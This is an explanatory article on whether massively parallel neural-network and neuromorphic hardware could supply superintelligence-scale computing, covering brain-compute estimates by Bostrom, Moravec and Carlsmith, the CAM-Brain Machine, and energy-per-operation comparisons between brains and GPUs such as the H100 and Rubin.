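# Massively parallel neural-network hardware as a route to superintelligence-scale computing

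## What the proposal is and how computing power is counted

Neural-network hardware is a chip or machine physically laid out like a neural network, with a very large number of small units that compute at once and memory close to them. Since the late 1980s, some engineers and forecasters have expected this hardware to supply the computing power for superintelligence. The alternative is conventional scaling, which adds computing power by using more and better digital processors with separate memory, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI training today.

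The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, including original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with other people. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they are not single intellects. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on, so the case for brain-like hardware has to rest on engineering.

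### The basic calculation

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. Schuman, Potok and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware*, write the output of unit *j* as

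$$y_j = f\left(\sum_{i=0}^{N} w_{i,j}\, x_i\right)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the output of unit *i*, *w<sub>i,j</sub>* is the weight of the connection from *i* to *j*, and *f* is the simple function. One common choice of *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A unit that receives 2 and 3 through weights of 0.5 and −1 has a sum of −2, so it outputs 0.

Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A layer's inputs can be written as a list of numbers (a vector), and its weights as a grid (a matrix) with one row for each receiving unit. A single matrix-vector multiplication then gives the weighted sums for the whole layer. Nearly all the arithmetic in a network consists of these multiplications.

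A layer in which 1,000 units each send their output to 1,000 others has a million connections, so one pass through it needs a million multiply-adds. A processor that does a billion multiply-adds a second, one after another, takes 1 millisecond. An array with a multiplier at every connection computes all the products in a single step. Even if its multipliers were very slow and took 1 millisecond each, the array would finish at the same time as the processor.

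To do this, the array needs a million multipliers where the processor needs one. They sit idle while the signal passes through the other layers, unless new inputs follow closely. Much of the later argument about neural-network hardware depends on whether the benefit justifies the extra hardware.

### How closely a chip can follow the network

Existing designs make the exchange to very different degrees. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the range as a trade-off between programmability and efficiency.

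A central processing unit (CPU), at the programmable end, has a modest number of powerful cores, can run any program, and fetches the network's weights from separate memory. A GPU has far more arithmetic units, each much simpler, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU from 2022, has 132 cores containing 528 matrix-multiplication units, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. It also has 16,896 general arithmetic units, called CUDA cores. By the textbook's estimate, each matrix unit does about 1,024 operations, or 512 multiply-adds, per clock cycle, which gives about 270,000 multiply-adds for the whole chip.

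Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is more specialised. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, whose core is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Weights load into the grid in advance and stay there while the inputs flow across it. Each cell multiplies its input by its own weight, adds the product to a running sum from its neighbour, and passes the sum on. Engineers call this design a systolic array. The grid resembles the wiring diagram of a small layer only until the chip loads the next tile of weights from separate memory. The 1,000-by-1,000 layer above would need sixteen tiles.

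Digital neuromorphic chips go further and keep the weights in place. A neuromorphic chip is neural-network hardware that also copies features of biological neurons, such as analog dynamics or spikes, which are brief pulses that a unit sends only when it has a signal to pass on. Some writers use the word for any hardware based on neural networks. The digital designs spread small blocks of memory across the chip, each beside the circuits that use its contents. IBM's TrueNorth, unveiled in 2014, has a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections, or synapses, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026).

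In an analog in-memory chip, the memory element does the multiplying. Each weight is the electrical conductance of a tiny device at the crossing of two wires. A voltage on one wire represents the input, the current through the device is voltage times conductance, and the currents from all the devices on the other wire add up. This is almost literally the million-multiplier array of the example. Real devices vary and drift, so the arithmetic is only approximate. The most specialized design is a chip with one trained model built permanently into its circuits, which can run nothing else.

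GPUs are therefore already massively parallel, and the dispute is about how much further to take that parallelism. When an H100 runs a language model with 70 billion weights, each of its roughly 270,000 multipliers has to work through about 260,000 weights in turn. A full neural layout would give every weight its own place in the hardware. Conventional chips have moved part of the way toward this. How To Scale Your Model notes that GPUs have increasingly come to resemble dedicated matrix-multiplication machines since the 2010s. An H100's matrix units perform about 990 trillion operations a second, compared with 66 trillion for its CUDA cores.

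### Why engineers expected a successor

The engineer Carver Mead recalled in a 2022 retrospective that people in 1989 assumed neural networks were programs for general-purpose computers. In 1990 he coined the word "neuromorphic" for analog chips that imitated biological nervous systems. Schuman and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 papers from 35 years of such work and tracked the reasons researchers gave for it.

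Parallelism was the most popular reason for building neural-network hardware in the early period. Neural designs differed from other parallel computers in having many very simple, densely connected units. The brain was the obvious model, since it gets its results from slow components working together. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to forecasting, arguing that because brain-like computation is highly parallel, "a great number of moderately fast processors" would be enough. This is a good argument for parallel machines but a weaker one for neural-network hardware, and Bostrom's own examples were ordinary processors sharing a box or a fast local network. In a postscript from October 1998, he came closer to the neural proposal. He welcomed a new method of stacking chips, because connections between chips had been a bottleneck for neural hardware, and suggested that stacking might in principle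 allow a cube of neural-network modules of any size.

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead argued that large adaptive analog systems also tolerate failing components better than conventional ones and use far less power. He therefore expected them to use whole silicon wafers. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into separate chips and discard the defective ones, but a network that can adapt around its faults might use the entire wafer.

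In a conventional computer, the weights travel from memory to the processor each time it needs them, which takes time and energy. Engineers call the resulting limit the von Neumann bottleneck. Keeping each weight beside the circuit that uses it removes much of this traffic. Low power became a prominent motive for building such hardware about a decade into the field's history, and by 2017 it was by far the most common motive that Schuman and colleagues found. The usual comparison is with the brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

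The last reason was that single processors would stop getting faster. Bostrom expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, though he thought other techniques could take over. Clock rates climbed from a few megahertz to 3–4 gigahertz by the early 2000s and have been nearly flat since, according to Katti and colleagues. The speed of a single core on a standard test rose almost a thousandfold between the late 1980s and 2010, then levelled off.

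However, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, from over 100 million in the mid-2000s to more than 10 billion in 2020, and the industry used them to add cores. The stall made parallelism unavoidable, but the parallel units did not necessarily have to be laid out like a network. Schuman and colleagues report that most researchers in the field expected neuromorphic systems to complement conventional computers rather than replace them, so replacing them entirely is the more ambitious version of the idea.

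### Operations, precision and batch size

The usual unit for comparing such different machines is the operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the 1,000-by-1,000 layer needs 2 million operations per input. Google's first TPU had 65,536 multipliers, each doing one multiply-add per cycle at 700 million cycles a second, so its peak speed was 92 trillion operations a second.

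Operations differ in precision, the number of bits that represent each value. Lower precision lets a chip do more operations in the same time. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. Katti and colleagues list it at 3,958 trillion, double the 8-bit figure, because vendors' headline figures often assume that half the weights are zero and that the chip can skip them. The spread is wider on newer hardware. NVIDIA rates an installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 160 billion billion operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 billion billion for 4-bit inference.

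Makers of neuromorphic chips often count synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one signal at one synapse. TrueNorth's rating of 26 billion synaptic operations a second therefore cannot be compared directly with a GPU's rate of 16-bit multiplications, although people often treat the two units as equivalent.

These are all peak figures, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that real workloads almost never reach them. How close they come depends a great deal on what the chip is doing. Training sets a network's weights from data, and inference runs the finished network. In both, a chip can process several inputs together, and the number of inputs is called the batch size. Batch size matters because the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for every input in the batch.

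At 16 bits, the example layer's million weights occupy 2 million bytes. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory (its memory bandwidth), so reading the weights takes about 0.6 microseconds. The arithmetic for a single input takes 2 nanoseconds at peak speed. With a batch size of one and the weights in main memory, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time. For the much larger layers of a language model, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* calculates that a GPU needs a batch of about 300 tokens (words or fragments of words), and a typical TPU about 240, before arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed.

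Large batches are easy to form in training, because all the data are available from the start, but often impossible in inference when a user is waiting. A test at batch size one favours hardware that keeps its weights in place, while a test at a large batch size favours the GPU, so a claim that a chip beats a GPU means little unless the batch size is given.

### Running a mind and training one

"Superintelligence-scale computing" can refer either to the number of operations per second a machine needs to run a mind at a useful speed, or to the total number of operations used to train the system. Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates, and they differ by orders of magnitude. A slow machine can eventually reach any total, since, as Mead puts it, "we can always get more operations by waiting longer", but a mind running on it would think more slowly.

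Today's language models take far more computation to train than to run. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text, a rule of thumb that Patel and Singh use for their estimates. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one H100 at its 16-bit peak about 200 years. Running the trained model takes only about two operations per weight for each token, or 140 billion per token, which the same chip could in principle do in a seventh of a millisecond.

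The number of operations used to train a model also doesn't determine how many it needs to produce each token. By the same rule, the older Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train and Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³, but Llama 2 70B needs about nine times as many operations per token.

The distinction between training a model and running it matters for neural-network hardware because a design may suit only one of them. A chip with permanent weights can run a model very fast but cannot help train it. Even among more flexible designs, most neuromorphic processors still run networks trained on GPUs or other conventional machines, according to Katti and colleagues. If such chips became the best way to run a superintelligence, it might still be trained on GPUs.

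Neither quantity measures ability. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather may perform as many operations as one that trains a language model. Bostrom stressed that superintelligence needs software, including learning rules and a suitable initial structure for the network, as well as hardware. In a later postscript to his paper, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed one of the lower estimates of the brain's computing power by October 2005, but he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence.

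## Forecasts that compared computers with the brain

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec and Bostrom each estimated how many operations per second would match a human brain, then extrapolated the growth of computer speed to predict when computers would reach that number. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, but Bostrom's was a thousand times higher. These forecasts don't specify what kind of machine will supply the computing power, so they could come true without any neural-network hardware.

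### Two estimates of the brain

Bostrom counted signals. He took the brain to have 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and assumed that each synapse passes on a signal 100 times a second, with about 5 bits in every signal. If one bit counts as one operation, the total is

$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{3}) \times 10^{2} \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. In a note he took up the objection that the exact timing of signals matters. Finer timing would multiply the figure by ten, but at the growth rates of the 1990s a factor of ten costs only three to five years.

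Bostrom's signal rate of 100 per second looks far too high. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, puts the average between 0.1 and 2 per second. It also puts the number of synapses at 180 to 320 trillion, instead of his 500 trillion. With those values, his formula gives between 9 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from that needed to match the retina, whose work engineers could already imitate. He described the retina as a sheet of about 100 million neurons that sends its output to the brain through a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take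 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the brain is compared with the retina by size or by number of neurons. Moravec used size, but the retina is densely packed with neurons, and by his own counts the brain has only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹². He had used neuron counts in an earlier version of the calculation, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later retrospective, he recalled that the answer then was 10 trillion, or 10¹³.

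The gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ also reflects different assumptions about what the computer would do. Bostrom's 10¹⁷ is for simulating every neuron. Moravec's 10¹⁴ allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a cell that can send 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. He assumed that very efficient programs would instead reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom accepted 10¹⁴ as a lower bound but pointed out that, unless engineers can work out how to replace those groups without first building a whole brain, the lower requirement will apply only after human-level AI exists.

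Simulating neurons in more detail raises the estimate further. In 2005 the Blue Brain project, run by IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, set out to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a computer doing 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom estimated that simulating the whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That figure covers only about a million groups of 10,000 neurons, a tenth of the neurons he had counted in 1997.

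### From a number to a date

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 trillion operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. His lower estimate, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was about six doublings away, so he expected computers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. For the upper estimate he gave about 2015 or 2024. Those two dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which is just over 17 doublings away. Computers would reach the rounded figure of 10¹⁷ a year or two sooner.

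These dates were for the best experimental machines, and Bostrom allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get the same computing power. Moravec also asked why anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were plentiful and inexpensive. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

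Bostrom argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. If a human-level AI's hardware doubled in speed, the AI would think twice as fast with no new software. A few more doublings would produce what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with roughly human abilities running much faster. One machine could also copy another's trained weights and gain its skills at once. He expected people to invest more in AI as it neared human level, which would speed up progress further.

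All this depended on the growth continuing, and he trusted the historical trend for only about fifteen years. He expected silicon to reach its limit around 2007 and listed several ways past it, including extreme ultraviolet light for printing finer circuits, extra layers on the chip, larger wafers and new materials such as gallium arsenide. The least speculative was joining many moderately fast processors, which needed no new physics. By August 2000 he was citing IBM's plans for Blue Gene, which was to exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second through massive parallelism. He now suggested interpreting Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance, in terms of how much computing power a given sum of money buys.

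The October 1998 postscript, which describes a cube of stacked network modules, is the part of the paper closest to neural-network hardware. Stacking promised to relieve the shortage of connections by using the faces of chips as well as their edges. A flat chip with a million units in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid has only about 4,000 positions along its edges where wires can leave, but a chip lying on top of another can in principle connect to it anywhere on its face. Bostrom expected the technique, which came from Irvine Sensors Corporation, to give the cube "high local connectivity and moderate non-local connectivity".

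He conceded a lot with the word "moderate", because distant modules in such a cube would still have to share relatively few wires. He gave no date, cost or speed for the cube, and none of his forecasts depended on it.

### The CAM-Brain Machine

Bostrom also mentioned that much bigger chips would become practical if they could tolerate errors, and he cited the AI researcher Hugo de Garis on evolvable hardware as a way to achieve this. De Garis was trying to build a brain with such hardware. His project began in 1993 at the ATR laboratories in Japan and aimed to reach a billion artificial neurons by 2001.

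De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe the hardware in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. The machine used 72 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire by loading new data. Together the chips formed a cube of 24 by 24 by 24 cells. Each cell could be a neuron, part of an axon (which carries a neuron's output), part of a dendrite (which collects its inputs), or blank. A string of about 91,000 bits, called the "chromosome", determined how the axons and dendrites grew through the cube.

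A genetic algorithm evolved the circuits. It grew a network from each chromosome in a population, compared the network's output with a target, and recombined and mutated the best chromosomes to make the next generation. A full run might test tens of thousands of networks. MIT's CAM-8, an earlier special-purpose machine, took up to 69 minutes for such a run, and the new machine's designers expected it to take about a second.

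The machine then stored the finished networks, called modules, in ordinary memory, which had room for 32,768 of them with up to 1,152 neurons each, or 37.7 million neurons in all. But the chips could hold only one module at a time. To run the whole artificial brain, the machine loaded a module, passed signals through it, saved the output and loaded the next one. Processing was highly parallel within each module, but the modules ran one after another, much as a conventional processor works through a large network in pieces. At full size, the machine could deliver about 5 × 10¹⁰ one-bit signals to its neurons each second. Bostrom's assumptions give the human brain 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second, a million times as many, with 5 bits in each.

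De Garis and colleagues reported small circuits that they had evolved in software before the machine was ready. One computed "exclusive or" (firing when exactly one of its two inputs was on) and scored 240 out of 256 after about 20 generations. Another produced pulses at set times. A third responded to a moving line, firing 35 more times in 90 steps than it did for random dots. These results are decent evidence that evolution can find useful small circuits when signals are restricted to one bit, a limit the team called "rather severe", but they are no evidence that thousands of such modules would work together. They planned to test this with a robot kitten that had 23 motors.

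Broderick (2002), *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, a mailing-list post, contains de Garis's account of what happened next. Four machines existed by then. Starlab, a research company in Brussels where de Garis had moved, bought one for $500,000 and received it in summer 2000. By his account, the old building lacked adequate cooling and wiring, and the machine worked properly only after a move. De Garis saw it run for about a month, evolving modules in a few seconds each. Then the hardware's designer switched it off over the internet in a dispute over the unpaid part of the price, and Starlab went bankrupt in 2001.

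The failure was therefore commercial, and the idea of building a brain from evolved modules was never tested. But De Garis wrote that even a successful machine would have needed replacing every five years, because Moore's law would have made it outdated.

### Neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's later work

After evolving the line detector, de Garis and colleagues wrote that they had no idea how it worked. They accepted this as a drawback of the method, which they said offered "superior engineering, but inferior science". Bostrom came to see this kind of ignorance as dangerous.

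Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and summarised several of its paths to machine intelligence that year in the article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. There, "neuromorphic AI" means a system that borrows some principles from the brain without being fully biologically realistic. The term describes the design of the mind and does not imply a neuromorphic chip. Bostrom preferred a more mathematical approach, because programmers following it would probably have to understand what they were building. Copying from the brain, like copying a classmate's exam answers, could succeed without much understanding. He objected to brute computing force for the same reason, since a massive amount of hardware can partly substitute for insight.

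He nevertheless thought neuromorphic AI quite likely to come before whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a copy on a computer. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, quotes him as reasoning that partial emulations could reveal enough of the brain's principles to build an AI before anyone had completed a full copy. A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, goes further and argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

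According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the book's third chapter, digital minds would have several hardware advantages over brains: components ten million times faster than neurons, communication about two million times faster, and room for far more components than fit in a skull. GPUs share these advantages, so the advantages are no particular reason to lay a chip out like a neural network.

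### Later estimates

The fullest review of the brain's computing power is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Bostrom's synapse count belongs here.
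- The functional method scales up from a part that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method starts from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Together they cap how much computing the brain could be doing.
- The communication method uses the brain's internal traffic as evidence. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

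He found mechanistic estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, a range that includes both figures from the 1990s. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. These are personal probabilities, and he warned that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned towards low numbers.

Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight because nobody is sure how much computation it would take to fully reproduce the retina, and the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher estimates than Moravec's, although Carlsmith considered them weak evidence.

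Researchers also disagree about how much detail a model of the neuron should start with. Some start with a simple model and ask for proof that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. Experiments have not settled the matter even for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had a map of the connections among its 302 neurons since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

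An estimate of this kind can suggest that a certain amount of computing is enough, if someone finds the right software. It cannot give the minimum, because the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient. It also assumes that the computer has all the memory and internal communication it needs, which is the most important assumption for neural-network hardware. Adam Marblestone, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, warned that separating memory from computing, as standard computers do, might add significant overhead.

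Moravec's figures show how large that overhead could be. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes, and expected a well-balanced computer to scan its whole memory in about a second. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 GPU does about ten times as many operations per second as he estimated for the brain, but at its memory bandwidth it would take 30 seconds to read 10¹⁴ bytes once. Bostrom's judgment that memory would be easier to supply than speed was about storage capacity. Capacity has also been a problem in at least one brain simulation, by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Carlsmith mentions. It would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. Izhikevich lacked the memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

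AI Impacts tried to measure communication directly. Its unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), from a supercomputer benchmark in which the machine searches a huge random network by following every link. A signal crossing a synapse is roughly comparable to a computer following one link, so the brain's score is the number of synapses times the average firing rate:

$$(1.8 \text{ to } 3.2) \times 10^{14} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 2) = (0.18 \text{ to } 6.4) \times 10^{14}$$

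In November 2014 the highest-scoring computer on the benchmark was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. That was just above the bottom of the brain's range and about a thirtieth of the top. Matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

The comparison is rough. Each point in the benchmark's network has about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand, and a spike may carry more information than one step of the search. But random networks are probably harder to search than the brain's, where many connections may be local. AI Impacts expected custom hardware to speed up arithmetic much more than communication, though it had not investigated this. If it is right, building a multiplier for every synapse would leave communication, the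 harder part of the problem, largely unsolved.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁴ operations per second (Bostrom) | 2004–2008 | Met: Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005 |
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁷ (Bostrom) | 2015–2024 | Met: Fugaku did about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ in a cheap machine (Moravec) | 2020s | Met: by 2020 a V100 GPU did about 10¹⁴ and cost about $10,000 |
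| Physical limit of 1997 silicon technology (Bostrom) | About 2007 | Partly right: clock rates stalled, but transistor counts kept rising |
| Billion-neuron artificial brain (de Garis and colleagues) | 2001 | Missed: the design published in 2000 held at most 37.7 million |
| Brain's basic principles understood well enough to copy (Bostrom) | About 2012 | Missed |
| Superhuman AI (Bostrom) | By about 2033 | Still open |

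The supercomputer dates hold up very well. Speeds doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005 and about every 17 months from 2005 to 2020, both within Bostrom's range. If growth was steady between the last two machines in the table, speeds would have crossed 10¹⁷ in late 2017 or 2018. The forecast of superhuman AI needs more careful reading, because Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had been setting out the case for it and personally gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033.

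None of the machines that met the hardware forecasts was laid out like a neural network. Blue Gene/L and Fugaku combined very large numbers of general-purpose processors, and the V100 is a GPU. Bostrom's general argument for parallelism was therefore right, but the machines that reached the two thresholds did not use the cube of network modules.

Computers passed the lower estimate in 2005 without reaching human-level AI, even though Moravec had argued that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". The obvious explanation is that the software was missing, but the hardware was also inadequate. The brain comparison could not reveal this because it covers only running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. Based on its arithmetic speed alone, Blue Gene/L could have run Llama 3 70B at well over a thousand tokens a second, but training the model on it would have taken more than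 750 years.

Moravec foresaw that training and use would be split between different computers. He wrote that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process large training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many cheaper machines.

Bostrom's expectations about learning were further off. He wrote in 1997 that backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. The method compares a network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change each weight. He also doubted that real situations could supply a correct answer for every output. Large language models, which have billions of weights, learn by this method. Their task is to predict the next token, so the text supplies the correct answers. Training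 takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the computation per token grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Total training time grew enormously, as he expected, but large numbers of GPUs could share the work.

He thought Hebbian learning might scale better. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when the two neurons it joins are active together, so each synapse can adjust using only local activity. That would have suited hardware that puts memory and computing in the same place. Backpropagation instead needs errors from the network's output, and it can process training examples in the large batches that GPUs handle best.

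## The energy cost of an operation, in brains and in chips

Moravec and Bostrom estimated how many operations the brain performs, and Mead calculated how much energy each one uses. His result is still the main theoretical argument for a different computer architecture. In 1990, he found that the brain was a billion times more energy-efficient than the chips of the day. Repeating the calculation with the newest GPU reduces the brain's advantage to a factor of about a thousand, and using a different estimate of the brain's activity reduces it further, to about four.

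### Mead's calculation

In *Neuromorphic electronic systems*, Mead started with a typical microprocessor, which did about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt. Each operation therefore took about 10⁻⁷ joules. A complete computer, with its circuit boards, fans and power supply, used about a hundred times as much energy per operation.

Mead then estimated how much digital chips could improve. He expected the smallest features of a transistor, which measured about 1 micrometre, to shrink tenfold in ten years, and thought that devices much smaller than that would stop working. A tenfold shrink fits 100 times as many transistors into the same area, and he expected the energy per operation to fall by about the same factor, to 10⁻⁹ joules.

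For the brain he assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about ten pulses a second, which makes 10¹⁶ operations a second. The brain does this on a few watts, so each operation costs roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules. A digital machine working at the same rate with the best foreseeable chips would need

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{7} \text{ watts}$$

or 10 megawatts. That covers only the chips, and Mead expected the rest of the machine to multiply it by 100 to 1,000.

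Mead did not think that nerve cells simply have better components than chips, because a nerve membrane controls its current with large populations of molecular channels, much as a transistor uses large populations of electrons. Charging a minimum-size transistor's gate, the terminal that switches it on and off, took about 10⁻¹³ joules. He expected this to fall to 10⁻¹⁵ joules within ten years, which is close to the brain's figure. But a complete digital operation used a million times as much energy as charging one gate.

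Mead traced the factor of a million to two causes. Wires accounted for a factor of 100, because a signal has to charge the whole wire that carries it, and the gate at the end is only a small part of the load. The remaining factor of 10,000 came from building operations out of logic gates, since a typical operation switched about 10,000 transistors.

To reduce the energy spent on wires, Mead proposed making algorithms more local so that data travel less. This works in digital chips as well as analog ones, and his group had already built digital chips that used 10 to 100 times less power this way. But to recover the factor of 10,000, engineers would have to give up logic gates and use the physics of the device to calculate. A digital chip reduces every voltage to a 0 or a 1, then rebuilds multiplication from AND and OR gates. In an analog circuit, a shared wire adds currents and a capacitor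 sums a current over time. At low voltages, a transistor's current rises exponentially with its gate voltage, as the current through a nerve membrane does with the voltage across the membrane. Charge trapped on an insulated piece of silicon can store a weight.

Only the second remedy requires analog hardware, and the first has since become more valuable. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) estimated that moving data makes general-purpose digital systems more than 1,000 times less energy-efficient, and reported that digital chips designed for local computation had reduced the power needed for the same operation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

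### The calculation with present chips

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without skipping any zero weights (the "dense" rate), and its rated power is 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes

$$\frac{700}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-13} \text{ joules}$$

or 0.35 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). Mead's 10¹⁶ operations a second would take about five H100s and 3.5 kilowatts, which is nearly 3,000 times less power than he thought digital chips would ever manage.

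Transistors kept shrinking well past 100 nanometres, the smallest size at which Mead expected them to work. Frank and Edwards (2023), in a talk titled *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, give a gate length of 12 nanometres for a process that IBM announced in 2021. The operation being measured has also changed. Mead's figure was for an instruction on a general-purpose processor, while the H100's is for a small multiplication or addition in a circuit that does little else and shares its control circuitry with many others.

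Rubin, the successor GPU that NVIDIA is now bringing into full production, continues this trend. NVIDIA rates it at up to 1.75 × 10¹⁶ dense 8-bit floating-point operations a second, and twice that at 4 bits. The company assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in its performance projections for a four-GPU version. That works out to 0.10 picojoules for an 8-bit operation and 0.05 for a 4-bit one, so 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second would take about 1 kilowatt. For a 100-megawatt site, NVIDIA quotes 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, or 0.14 picojoules each.

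Much of the improvement is specific to low-precision arithmetic. Between the H100 and Rubin, the energy of an 8-bit operation fell by a factor of 3.4, but that of a 16-bit operation fell only by a factor of 1.6, from 0.71 to 0.45 picojoules. Rubin is also 70 times slower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating-point numbers. Energy per operation therefore depends heavily on which arithmetic the designers chose to favour. These figures assume peak rates, and a chip that has to wait for data uses more energy per operation.

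### Why a synaptic event is not an 8-bit operation

Frank and Edwards redid Mead's calculation for the brain with different assumptions. Like Mead, they assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, but with an average of 0.7 pulses a second, which makes 700 trillion synaptic events a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by that rate gives 28.6 femtojoules per event (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), nearly 300 times Mead's figure. The lower firing rate accounts for a factor of 14 and the higher power for a factor of 20.

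On this estimate, an H100 operation uses 12 times as much energy as a synaptic event, and a Rubin operation uses less than 4 times as much. But a synaptic event could also use more energy than an H100 operation. With AI Impacts' ranges for the number of synapses and their firing rate, the brain's 20 watts comes to between 31 and 1,100 femtojoules per event, and the top of that range is three times what an H100 uses for an 8-bit operation.

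None of this makes a GPU as efficient as a brain, because a synaptic event is not equivalent to an arithmetic step. Mead called synaptic events "complex operations". A pulse does more than add the synapse's weight to a running total, which a single addition could reproduce. The synapse's response also depends on the voltages on both sides of it, and synapses can change with experience. Katti and colleagues note that present devices also leave out chemical signalling and computation in the neuron's branches, and that nobody knows which of these processes matter for intelligence.

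The comparison also depends on how a program handles silent synapses. A program that updated all 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond would do 10¹⁸ multiply-adds a second to reproduce only 7 × 10¹⁴ events, or about 1,400 per event. At Rubin's 8-bit rate, that would take about 200 kilowatts. Skipping the silent synapses would avoid nearly all of this arithmetic, which is one reason to build chips that communicate by spikes.

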